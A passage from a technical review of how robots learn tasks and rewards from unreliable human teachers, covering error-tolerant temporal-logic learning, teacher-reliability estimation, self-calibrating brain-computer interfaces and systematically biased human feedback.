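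The smaller ε looks better in the last row only because the robot repeated its question. As with Advise, trusting the teacher too much is riskier when feedback is rare, and a robot with three questions and dozens of possible clauses will test few clauses more than once.

A larger tolerance can preserve a true rule when a few demonstrations break it by mistake, but it can also preserve a coincidental pattern that a few demonstrations contradict. This happened when Shah and colleagues collected 71 demonstrations of table setting from six people and set ε so that one violating demonstration would cancel four satisfying ones. With the prior that favours long chains, the most probable formula contained a rule nobody had intended, that the fork goes down before the spoon. Only four of the 71 demonstrations broke this rule, so even if each cancelled four others, 51 would still support it. With the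 other prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable.

### Performing the most doubtful execution

Demonstrations alone are a poor way to discover that a rule does not exist, because a teacher who happens to put the fork down first may never show the alternative. Shah and colleagues have the robot perform the alternative and ask whether it is acceptable. The robot calculates the probability that an execution is acceptable by adding up the probabilities of all the formulas that execution satisfies. It then chooses the execution whose probability is closest to one half. If every mark is equally likely to be wrong, this is also the question with the highest expected information gain, the measure used earlier for comparisons.

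They tested the strategy in simulation, with up to five places to visit and five threats to avoid. The robot received two demonstrations and then between one and six further executions, with 200 randomly drawn formulas for each number of further executions. In the active condition, it chose the most uncertain execution and received a mark for it. In the random condition, it performed random actions and received a mark. In the third condition, the teacher gave more demonstrations.

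The researchers measured each formula's similarity to the true one as the number of clauses they share divided by the number of distinct clauses across the two, then averaged this over the belief. The active condition came closest to the true formula, and its lead grew with the number of executions. With further demonstrations, the belief became just as certain but favoured formulas less similar to the true one. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations push the belief towards formulas with too many rules. The simulated teacher never made a mistake, so the experiment shows that choosing good questions helps, but it doesn't test how well the method tolerates wrong answers.

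### Teaching a robot to set a table

The user study began in the laboratory and moved online because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Shah and colleagues recruited 18 people for the in-person phase and lost three to a hardware failure. The remaining 15 taught Task 1, in which the robot had to place a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl in that order, and a knife and fork at any time. Of the 12 people in the remote phase, six taught Task 1 and six taught Task 2. In Task 2, the dinner plate had to come before the bowl, the knife and fork were optional, and the small plate had to stay off the table.

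Each person gave two demonstrations, by hand in the laboratory or by commanding the robot remotely. They then marked three executions that the robot chose and watched three more that showed what it had learned.

| | People | Median similarity to the true formula | True formula ranked first | Top formula wrong by one clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (15 in person, 6 remote) | 21 | 0.87 | 14 | 4 |
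| Task 2 (all remote) | 6 | 0.78 | 2 | 2 |
| Both tasks | 27 | 0.83 | 16 | 6 |

The paper does not separate the Task 1 results by phase, so we cannot tell from them whether teaching remotely made a difference. Task 2 looks harder, which would make sense because the robot has to learn that two objects are optional, but six people are too few to be sure.

None of the 81 final executions, three for each person, produced an incorrect table. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because the robot plans to satisfy as much of its belief as it can and may follow unnecessary rules while still setting the table correctly. The study also had no group that taught by demonstration alone, and Shah and colleagues don't report how often people marked an execution wrongly.

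### Other ways to learn from mislabelled examples

Many methods for learning temporal formulas search for the smallest formula that accepts every example labelled good and rejects every example labelled bad, without estimating how probable each candidate formula is. A single wrong label can make this search fail or produce an overly complicated formula, because a long enough formula can fit any set of labels, including the mistakes.

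Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, instead look for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a chosen share κ of the examples. They translate the search into a MaxSAT problem, which has true-or-false variables and two kinds of constraint. The hard constraints ensure that the variables describe a valid formula and apply it correctly to every example. Each soft constraint is satisfied if the formula agrees with one example's label, and the solver satisfies as many of these as possible. The algorithm starts with formulas of size 1 and increases the size until the share of misclassified examples is at most κ.

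They tested it on 148 sets of examples, with and without flipping up to 5% of the labels in each set, and stopped each run after 15 minutes:

| Method | Unfinished runs, correct labels | Unfinished runs, up to 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 36 | 124 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.001 | 47 | 130 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 87 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 40 |

The tolerance helped most when it was well above the actual error rate. But the researchers measured running time and formula size, not how often the algorithm found the true formula. With a κ of 0.1, the algorithm can also ignore a real rule if only 8% of the examples depend on it. For example, a robot could fail to learn that it must never touch the glass because few examples showed anyone touching it. The survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) notes that almost all constraint-based learners could allow for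 noise in a similar way, if their solvers support it.

A recording can also be wrong even when its label is right, for example when a camera misses the moment the plate goes down. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) groups each observed recording with every recording that differs from it in at most k details. The formula must fit at least one recording in each group, though a limited share of the groups may fail. The results are preliminary. In one test, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four cases, the method found "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the direction of the rule and leaves out the temperature. An earlier method with the same prior knowledge found the same formula in one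 of the four cases and was much faster.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes a different problem, caused by repeated sensor errors, in agents that track their progress through a task with a small state machine. The agent updates its belief about its progress after each noisy reading as if the readings were independent, so if it stands still and keeps receiving the same doubtful reading, it becomes increasingly certain that an event has happened. An earlier remedy trains a neural network to recognise such repetition, but needs perfect labels during training.

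Some recent work still assumes a teacher who makes no mistakes. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, November 2026), the learner lists every formula up to a certain size, as many as 5.1 million, and deletes those that disagree with a label. It then asks the teacher about a sequence of events on which two remaining formulas differ. When it compared all the remaining formulas, it identified all 36 target formulas in every run, after ten initial labels and an average of 6.2 more for unrestricted sequences. The teacher was a program that always answered correctly. One wrong label would permanently delete the true formula, and Roy and Huang leave noisy labels to future work.

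The teacher could give hints by answering questions such as "Is something required missing?" The learner used the answer either to decide which formulas to compare first or to restrict the search to formulas of the suggested kind. In tests with wrong hints, all 180 runs still succeeded when the hints affected only the order of comparison, but the number fell to 117 when they restricted the search. The learner widened a restricted search only if no formula in it fitted the labels, so a wrong formula that happened to fit could end the search too early.

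### Acting while several formulas remain possible

A robot often has to set the table before it knows which formula is right. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) compares four aims for this situation. The robot can satisfy the most likely formula, or as many formulas as possible regardless of their probabilities. It can also use minimum regret, which means maximising the total probability of the formulas it satisfies. Or it can drop the least likely formulas, up to a chosen risk, and apply minimum regret to the rest.

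To plan, the robot rewrites each formula after every step so that it contains only what must still happen. Once the plate is down, for example, the clause "no bowl until the plate" is complete and disappears. The remaining parts of the formulas serve as a memory of the steps so far, so the robot can use ordinary reinforcement learning. With 25 candidate formulas for a table with eight objects, there were 3,025 combinations of remaining parts. Multiplied by the 256 possible states of the table, this gave 774,400 states. (In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025), the uncertainty is of the opposite kind: the robot knows the formula, such as "go to region 1, then region 2", but has only a belief about where the regions are.)

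The 25 formulas came from 30 of the earlier human demonstrations. The true formula was among them but ranked only fourth, and the most likely one lacked an ordering rule. Shah and colleagues ran three of the aims on a robot arm and in simulation:

| Aim | Formulas considered | Runs that broke a rule, robot (of 20) | Rule violations, simulation (20,000 runs) | Different placement orders, simulation |
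|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely formula | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Risk of 30% | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Risk of 10% | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |

Considering only two more formulas removed nearly all the violations. Minimum regret was the safest but least flexible. The robot used fewer than a third of the 6,720 valid orders because it also obeyed rules that were probably unnecessary.

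This caution works when one execution can satisfy all the plausible formulas. Shah and colleagues also constructed a case where none can. Two formulas, with probabilities of 5% and 15%, forbid a place that a third formula, with a probability of 80%, requires the agent to visit. An agent that satisfies as many formulas as possible follows the two unlikely ones, while an agent that minimizes regret follows the third. If some formulas are in the belief only because of a teacher's mistakes, counting formulas without weighting them by probability gives the mistaken ones as much influence as any other.

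## Can a robot learn how reliable a teacher is and what the signals mean?

Most of the methods described so far need someone to tell the robot how reliable the teacher is. Shah and colleagues chose ε by hand for table setting, and Advise assumes the teacher's consistency is known. A robot can instead treat reliability as unknown, as I-SABL does with a teacher's habits of silence, and estimate it from the same answers it uses to learn the task.

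### One belief about task and teacher

The robot keeps a probability for every pair of a candidate task and a value of the teacher parameter, here the error rate ε:

new belief in (task, ε) ∝ P(signal | task, ε) × old belief in (task, ε)

The robot computes its belief in a task by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain that task. It estimates the teacher's reliability the same way, by adding up the probabilities of the pairs that contain each value of ε.

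Suppose the coffee robot has two equally likely candidate tasks, A and B. It also considers its teacher equally likely to be careful (wrong 10% of the time) or careless (wrong 40% of the time). It asks the teacher about A several times.

| Answers about A | Teacher is careful | Task is A | Task is A, assuming ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| yes, yes | 61% | 87% | 98.8% |
| yes, yes, no | 27% | 68% | 90% |
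| yes, yes, no, no | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| yes, yes, no, no, yes | 12% | 64% | 90% |

The robot trusts the teacher more when the answers agree and less when they contradict each other. The first "yes" raises the belief in A from 50% to 75%, but the fifth answer, also a "yes", raises it only from 50% to 64%. A robot that assumes an ε of 0.1 gives both answers the same weight.

The joint belief also removes a weakness of Advise, which treats two "right" labels the same as 52 "right" and 50 "wrong". In this example, two "yes" answers give A a probability of 87%, while 52 "yes" and 50 "no" give it 69%. (A contradictory record can also mean that neither A nor B is the intended task, which is the subject of a later section.)

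A robot may also not know how a teacher chooses examples. *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) describes a robot that has to sort screws into short and long. In each round, the person points at one short screw. Some people point at any short screw, while others choose the longest one that still counts as short. If the person chose the longest, the boundary between short and long is just above that screw, but if they chose any short screw, it could be much higher. The robot can tell the two kinds of teacher apart over several rounds, because those who choose the longest short screw keep choosing screws of about the same length.

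Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 people, half using each strategy. A robot with a joint belief made fewer sorting errors than one that assumed everyone used the same strategy, and fewer than one that allowed for both strategies but never learned which one a person was using. In another test, 90% of the people pointed at the longest short screw, but the robots started by assuming an even split. The robot with the joint belief still came to perform as well as one that knew each person's strategy.

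In a second simulation, people demonstrated routes through a grid, and some favoured cells with a high immediate reward. The robot could not tell how strong this tendency was, but it still chose better routes than robots with a fixed assumption. Both simulations assume that people never change their strategy in response to the robot.

### Fitting β for each kind of feedback

A person may answer comparisons almost perfectly and still be clumsy with a joystick. Jeon and colleagues' formula allows a separate β for each kind of signal, but designers often use the same value for all of them, commonly 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether using a single value matters.

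The researchers first gave simulated people four reward functions that the robot also knew, and collected five pieces of feedback on each. The robot chose the β that made this feedback most probable. It then inferred an unknown reward function from five new pieces of feedback. The experiments tested demonstrations, comparisons and decisions about when to stop the robot, in grid worlds where the reward depended on the colour of each cell. When the feedback was very noisy, the robot with the fitted β did much better than one that assumed a β of 1, and about as well as one that knew the true value.

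Fitting β also helped when the simulated people were shortsighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, although they did not follow the Boltzmann model. It did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of a good outcome. The best-fitting β for an optimist varied between reward functions, so a value from the calibration tasks did not carry over well.

In a user study, seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the controls slippery so that demonstrations would be difficult. They fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. The fitted value improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. With seven people and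 one type of task, the study gives little evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

The best question to ask also depends on β. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, asking for demonstrations first and comparisons later worked best, but Ghosal and colleagues found that the best order depends on the teacher. Even when both types of feedback had the same β, demonstrations were more informative when β was high, and comparisons were more informative when it was low. A nearly random demonstrator chooses among a huge number of paths, many of which reveal little about the reward. The robot can leave those paths out when it asks for a comparison.

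### Why overestimating β does more harm

Suppose a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by some gap in reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove that

P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β × gap)

The likelihood of the true reward therefore falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a robot that assumes a high β treats a single mistake as overwhelming evidence against that reward, as in the earlier comparison of the two standard teacher models.

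Underestimating β has no comparable effect. If the person picks the best of n options, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at least 1/n, however low the assumed β is. Ghosal and colleagues go further and claim that the true reward is then always among the best-fitting ones. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is false in general because a reward function that favors the chosen option by a wider margin fits better than the true one. The 1/n bound is still enough to explain why overestimating and underestimating β have different effects.

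In one example, two equally likely tasks disagree about which of two options is better, with a gap of 1 between the options under either task. The teacher's true β is 1, and the robot asks five times.

| Assumed β | Belief in the true task after 4 correct answers and 1 wrong | After 2 correct and 3 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 65% | 45% |
| 1 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 99.99997% | 0.7% |

This teacher gives three or more wrong answers about 12% of the time. Overestimating β makes the robot almost certain of the wrong task when most answers are wrong, but adds less than 5 percentage points to an already high belief when most are right. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a lower β when unsure, much as Jonnavittula and Losey recommend underestimating what a person could have demonstrated.

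Guessing too low a value for β still causes problems when the robot chooses its own questions. In one simulation, the true β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, so the default of 1 made comparisons look less useful than they were. Using the correct values to choose questions was particularly important there. In another simulation, where the default was too high for every kind of feedback, using the correct values to interpret the answers mattered more.

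### What answers alone cannot settle

If a teacher picks the better of two trajectories 73% of the time, the teacher's reliability β and the reward gap could both be 1, or β could be 10 and the gap 0.1, because only their product affects the answers. More answers about the same pair won't show which explanation is right.

This often does no harm when a single teacher gives one kind of feedback, since doubling every reward leaves the best trajectory unchanged. It becomes a problem when the robot has to weigh one teacher against another, or comparisons against demonstrations. A teacher who is right more often may be more reliable or may just have been asked easier questions.

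Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, show that a shared comparison solves the problem between teachers. If p is the probability that a teacher picks the better option, then

β × gap = log(p / (1 − p))

The gap is the same for everyone who compares the same pair. If one teacher is right 73% of the time and another 88%, the products of β and the gap are 1 and 2, so the second teacher's β is twice the first's. To get the actual β values, the robot has to know the gap, which Ghosal and colleagues' calibration tasks provide. They acknowledge that such tasks can be impractical, because people have to give feedback as if they wanted something the researchers chose for them.

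Freedman and colleagues tested their estimate with two simulated teachers whose β values were 0.01 and 1. After 1,000 random steps, the estimate had a mean squared error of 0.061, and they describe it as accurate. That is a typical error of about 0.25, which is small enough to tell these two teachers apart but large compared with the smaller β of 0.01.

### Several teachers, some of them wrong on purpose

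In 2021, *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* extended Advise to estimate each trainer's consistency, C, while the agent learns. The agent starts with C = 0.5 and alternates between two steps. First it estimates how likely an action is to be the best one, using both the labels and its own experience of the game. Then it calculates how often the trainer's labels agree with that estimate:

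C = (P(best) × number of "right" labels + P(not best) × number of "wrong" labels) / number of labels

If the agent is 95% sure that an action is the best one, and a trainer has called it "right" once and "wrong" nine times, the agent estimates that the share of the trainer's labels that are correct is (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9)/10 = 0.14. The agent averages such estimates over the situations it meets, giving more weight to those with more feedback.

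An agent can still learn from labels that are mostly wrong, like this trainer's, if it reverses them. It can learn as much from a trainer who is always wrong as from one who is always right. A "right" from a trainer with a consistency of 0.2 divides the odds that an action is best by 4, and one from a trainer with a consistency of 0.8 multiplies them by 4.

The test used Pac-Man and eight simulated trainers. Their consistencies were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, and each trainer commented 20% of the time. The estimates of the trainers' consistencies converged on the true values, and the agent learned faster than one without trainers or one that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for everyone. With one trainer at a time, consistencies of 0.2 and 0.8 led to very similar results.

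The agent could recognise a trainer whose feedback was reversed because the game also gave it points, which were evidence about the best action independent of the trainers. The method also assumes that each trainer is equally consistent in every situation, so it would miss someone who is unreliable only in certain ones.

### Choosing whom to ask

A robot that knows its teachers differ in reliability can choose which one to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a less reliable teacher is often more informative than the most reliable one. A perfectly rational teacher always picks the better option, however small the difference. A less rational teacher makes more errors when the options are close, so the errors also show how large the difference is, just as the contradictory answers about the mug suggested that two trajectories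 were about equally good. The algorithm is given every teacher's β and asks the teacher whose answer should bring the robot's belief closest to the truth. In simulation, it outperformed always asking the most rational teacher.

Freedman and colleagues give an example where the best choice depends on how strongly a person prefers one option to another. A program recommends research conferences to a student who prefers applied papers to benchmark papers and benchmark papers to theory. At one conference, 80% of papers are applied and 20% are theory. At another, 20% are applied and 80% are about benchmarks. Suppose benchmark papers are worth 5 points to the student and theory papers 1. The first conference is better if applied papers are worth 8 points, and the second is better if they are worth 6, even though the order of preference is the same in both cases.

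Their algorithm treats the problem as a POMDP. At each step, it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper. The professors have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 1,000 steps, the algorithm earned more than methods that asked questions on a fixed schedule and then stopped. However, the researchers had those methods ask only the professor with a β of 0.01, who picks the better paper 52% of the time even when the gap is 7 points.

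A more informative comparison is with a version of the same algorithm that could not choose the professor. That version earned less and typically failed to identify the best conference. In a second simulation, the "teachers" were three kinds of COVID-19 test with different costs and accuracies. The algorithm identified the more effective of two vaccines while running few tests.

### Trust, ignore or invert

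Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each expert a trust value α that takes the place of β and can also be negative:

P(expert prefers the first trajectory) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × gap))

The gap is the reward of the first trajectory minus that of the second. The expert tends to prefer the trajectory with the higher reward when α is positive and the one with the lower reward when α is negative. When α is near zero, the answers are close to random. The method learns all the trust values together with a neural network that represents the reward. Each answer that agrees with the current reward raises the expert's trust value, and each one that disagrees lowers it.

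This creates a second ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted answers the same. The data fit equally well whether one of four experts is reversed or the other three are. A robot that learned the wrong version would try to do the task as badly as possible.

Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by siding with the majority of experts. They start with equal trust in every expert and a reward of zero for every trajectory, so the first update is roughly a vote. If the reward starts with large random values instead, the method assigns more trust to whichever experts happen to agree with those values. The table shows how often the method learned the reward the right way round, rather than inverted, in 200 simulated runs.

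| Experts | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

In a larger test with ten experts, the method found the correct version about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones. When reversed experts were the majority, it took their feedback as correct and inverted the reliable experts' feedback.

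With three reliable experts and one reversed expert, a simulated robot arm learned a sweeping task with a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. A standard method that trusted all four experts equally stayed near zero. In a walking task with two reliable and two random experts, adding a reversed expert gave a score of 533 after 500 comparisons, while adding a third random expert gave 263. The gap had closed by 3,000 comparisons. These results suggest that a consistently wrong teacher is useful. An expert who reversed only some answers received a trust value near or slightly above zero.

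All the experts were simulated, and each one's reliability stayed constant. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the data determine the reward and the trust values, apart from sign and scale, but the proof requires experts to share some comparisons. In the robot tasks the experts shared none, so the method relied on the neural network to connect their answers. The researchers also warn that someone who wants something different can look like a reversed expert. Inverting that person's answers would reverse a legitimate preference.

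### When the robot does not know which signal means "yes"

A reversed expert still uses "yes" and "no", or picks one of two trajectories. But when people use gestures, sounds in an unfamiliar language or brain signals, the robot may not know what any signal means. The usual solution is a calibration session, in which people produce signals with known meanings. *The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) presents a vault that needs no such session. The user thinks of a four-digit code, and the vault's screen colours some digits yellow and the others grey. The user presses a button to show the colour of the next digit in the code, but the buttons are unmarked, and only the user knows which ones mean yellow. The vault has to work out both the digit and what the buttons mean, and it needs each to infer the other.

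The solution is to test each task the person might have in mind. In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, by Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid, and a person reacts to each move with a signal that means either "correct" or "incorrect". The agent assumes that one candidate task is the right one, works out which of its past moves were correct under that task, and labels the signals accordingly. It repeats this for every other candidate, which produces several sets of labels for the same signals. Similar signals should have the same label under the right task, but a wrong task will mislabel some of them, so the signals labeled "correct" will overlap with those labeled "incorrect".

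A T-shaped corridor with a possible goal at each end of the bar illustrates this. In a simplified version, the person wants the agent to go to the left end and responds with one of two unfamiliar sounds, "ba" or "du".

| Move | Sound | Label if the goal is on the left | Label if the goal is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left along the bar | ba | correct | incorrect |
| Right along the bar | du | incorrect | correct |
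| Up the stem | ba | correct | correct |
| Down the stem | du | incorrect | incorrect |

If the goal is on the left, "ba" always means "correct" and "du" always means "incorrect". If it is on the right, each sound sometimes means "correct" and sometimes "incorrect". A goal on the left is therefore the better explanation, and the agent also learns what the sounds mean.

Real signals vary, so the agent measures how consistent they are. For each candidate task, it fits one bell-shaped distribution to the signals labelled "correct" and another to those labelled "incorrect". It then leaves out one signal at a time and checks how well the others predict it, taking into account how often such predictions are wrong. The task's score is the product of these results. The agent compares tasks in pairs and accepts one when its score is more than 90% of the two scores' sum in every comparison. After completing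 that task, it treats the task's labels as true for all the past signals, so it learns the next task faster.

The first two rows of the table show the method's symmetry problem. If the agent moves only along the bar, both goals explain the sounds perfectly, with opposite meanings. If it moves only up and down the stem, it learns the meanings but nothing about the goal, so it needs both kinds of move. In a straight corridor with a goal at each end, where the agent can only move left or right, it could never resolve the ambiguity. Hosseini and colleagues need a reliable majority to choose between two mirror-image explanations, whereas this method needs some moves that are correct under both goals or incorrect under both.

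The agent therefore has to plan its moves. It chooses moves for which the expected signal differs most between the likely tasks, because the tasks imply either different labels for the move or different meanings for the signals. In simulations with 25 possible goals, this worked better than considering only uncertainty about the task. An agent that always headed for the most probable goal rarely identified the correct one.

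### Tests with brain signals

Grizou and colleagues designed the method for people who control a device through electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. When someone sees a device make a wrong move, their brain responds differently than it does to a correct move. After 30 to 40 minutes of calibration, software can usually distinguish the two responses with about 80% accuracy.

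The researchers tested their self-calibrating method on EEG recordings from an earlier study and compared it with decoders calibrated on 200, 300 or 400 labelled signals. Their method made no errors on the first task. The calibrated decoders got the first task right 73 to 76% of the time with the clearest recordings and 23 to 50% with the poorest. With the clearest recordings, the self-calibrating method completed about 20 tasks in 500 steps, while a decoder calibrated for 400 steps had only 100 left for tasks.

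The calibrated decoders were never updated after calibration ended, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. The self-calibrating method also becomes very slow when signals are poor. It did not reach a decision within 500 steps in tests with artificial data that a calibrated decoder could classify with only 50 to 60% accuracy. Making no decision is safer than choosing the wrong goal, but it would be little help to someone waiting for a device to move.

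Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, tested the approach live because recordings cannot show how people react to the agent. Eight people guided a device to positions on a grid. The participants had usable control from the start without calibration. The method still assumes that each signal's meaning stays fixed, although people may change how they respond if they think a robot has misunderstood them.

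### From a list of goals to a face

Trying every task in turn works for 25 goals, but not when the possibilities form a continuous range. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025) extends the idea to finding a face that someone has in mind. The researchers recorded EEG from 29 people, who each kept a face in mind while other computer-generated faces appeared every half-second. An image generator represents each face as a list of 512 numbers, so the researchers could calculate the distance between any two faces.

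The CURSOR algorithm assumes that a given face is the target and calculates how far each displayed face is from it. It then trains a simple linear model to predict those distances from the brain responses. If the assumed face is the right one, the predictions should be unusually accurate. However, a face far from all the others is at nearly the same distance from each of them, so its distances are easy to predict even without brain data. CURSOR therefore repeats the training with the brain responses shuffled and divides the prediction error from the shuffled responses by the error from the real ones. The face with the highest ratio is the best candidate.

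On average, the true face ranked between sixth and seventh out of 60 candidates, compared with about 30th by chance. When the algorithm searched for a face instead of choosing from a list, the result was an average distance of 0.93 from the target. In a separate study, 53 people could not distinguish the original from faces up to a distance of 1.6 away.

These results come from 9,234 brain responses pooled across participants, who had looked for different faces. To give the data a single target, the researchers replaced the displayed faces with new ones at the same distances from a chosen target. The test therefore assumes that a brain response depends only on how far a face is from the target, not on how it differs. The search also used a simplified version of the face data, with 10 numbers per face instead of 512. Nobody has yet shown that the algorithm can find a face during a live session,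 or that it works with a new person.

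## What happens when people err in the same direction every time?

Estimating a teacher's reliability protects a robot against random mistakes, but many human errors are systematic. People give in to temptation, plan only a few steps ahead or misunderstand what a robot can do, and each of these biases their feedback in the same direction every time. If the robot treats these errors as noise, more feedback makes its belief about the task less accurate.

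### More evidence for the wrong task

Suppose a person steers a fruit-picking robot to show it where to pick. A nearby tree has poor fruit, and a distant tree has good fruit. On reflection, the person would say the distant tree is worth 3 points and the near one 1 point, after accounting for the trip. But the person is short-sighted and steers to the near tree every time. The robot starts with two candidate tasks, the true one and one with the two values swapped, and treats them as equally likely. It assumes a Boltzmann teacher with a β of 1.

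Under this teacher model, the person steers to the near tree with probability 12% if the intended task is the true one, and 88% if the swapped task is the true one. Each demonstration therefore multiplies the odds on the wrong task by about 7.4. The last column of the table shows the results if the robot also starts the lesson with a 10% probability that the teacher takes the quick reward whatever the task.

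| Demonstrations | Belief in the true task, Boltzmann teacher only | Belief in the true task, short-sighted teacher also possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 15% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 37% |
| 50 | almost 0 | 50% |

The belief in the last column recovers because the teacher is too consistent to be a Boltzmann teacher who prefers the near tree. Such a teacher would still steer to the distant tree 12% of the time, so the probability of choosing the near tree 50 times in a row would be only 0.2%. The robot concludes that the teacher is short-sighted and that the demonstrations carry no information about the task. It no longer holds the wrong belief, but it needs a different kind of evidence to learn what the person wants.

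Assuming a lower β only delays the error. With a β of 0.2, the robot becomes as certain of the wrong task after 25 demonstrations as it did after five with the higher one. Estimating β from the same demonstrations can make things worse, because a teacher who always errs in the same way looks reliable. Large preference datasets have the same problem when labellers' errors depend on some feature of the answers.

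### What the wrong teacher model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this cost for a range of biases. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines how a perfectly rational agent values a situation:

value of a state = maximum over actions of the expected (reward + γ × value of the next state)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different kinds of irrational people:

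| Part changed | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| The maximum | Boltzmann choice: the person sometimes takes a worse action |
| The probabilities of the next states | Optimism, pessimism, or an exaggerated sense of control over chance |
| The reward | Large amounts count for less than they should, and losses can weigh more than gains |
| The sum of present and future reward | Only the most intense moment counts |
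| The discounting | Short-sightedness |

The researchers simulated people with these biases in 20 random worlds of ten states each. The robot watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated its belief over 64 possible reward functions. When it assumed that a biased person was a Boltzmann chooser, it could end up with a less accurate belief than the one it started with, in which case it would have done better to ignore the person.

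In a small grid example that resembles the fruit trees, a person who plans at most four steps ahead heads for a small reward nearby because the large one is farther away than that. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choice can explain this route only if the near reward is not much smaller than the distant one, so it misjudges the values of the two rewards.

In many cases, the robot did better than with the Boltzmann assumption even when its model of the person had the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when the model mixed up two forms of short-sightedness: planning a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting later rewards too steeply. However, each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have several at once, and someone still has to tell the robot which biases to consider.

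### How a known bias can help

Chan and colleagues found that a robot with the correct model of a biased person could learn more from 30 steps of data than it did from a rational person. This held for at least one strength of every bias they tested except the distorted perception of gains and losses, although they had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. Biased people can be more informative because rational people with different preferences often act identically, and a bias may make their actions differ.

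In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The robot had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead did the same if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The geometric mean of the probability the robot gave to the true weight was 50% for drivers who planned three steps ahead and 44% for five steps. For seven steps it was 25%, no better than guessing among the four weights.

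Random errors can also help, because how often they occur shows how large a gap in reward is, as in the work on choosing which teacher to ask.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. They have not tried this with real people, and they note that the robot would benefit only if it had a precise model of the bias. Getting only the type of bias right reduces the damage from a wrong model, but doesn't make biased people more informative than rational ones.

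### Raters who misunderstand the robot

People whose judgment is sound given what they believe can still give misleading feedback if they are wrong about the robot. The visitors who mistook a coffee robot's tight grip for an error had this problem. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids the living room because it slips on hardwood. An owner who doesn't know about the slipping gives it a low rating for leaving the room dirty. If asked for more ratings, the owner would repeat the same complaint.

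Their method, GeReL, infers two things together: the rater's reward function and the rater's belief about what each of the robot's actions does. It assumes that the rater imagines the best behaviour given that reward and that belief, and then compares the robot with it:

expected rating = highest rating × (product of the probabilities of the robot's actions)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of actions, and each probability is the chance of that action in the behaviour the rater imagines. Computing the exact probability distribution over rewards and rater beliefs is too hard, so the method adjusts simpler distributions until they approximate it.

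In a simulated grid, raters believed that the robot's "up" and "down" commands were reversed. GeReL recovered the pattern of rewards. Two other methods, which assumed that the raters understood the robot, learned roughly the opposite, placing high rewards where the raters saw penalties.

Gong and Zhang then tested the method with people. A robot had to fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain, and could use an umbrella at the risk of spilling. All participants saw the same seven demonstrations, but some saw a humanoid robot and others a wheeled one. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill while using the umbrella. Before watching, participants expected the opposite, rating the risk of spilling at 3.58 out of 5 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the wheeled robot. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

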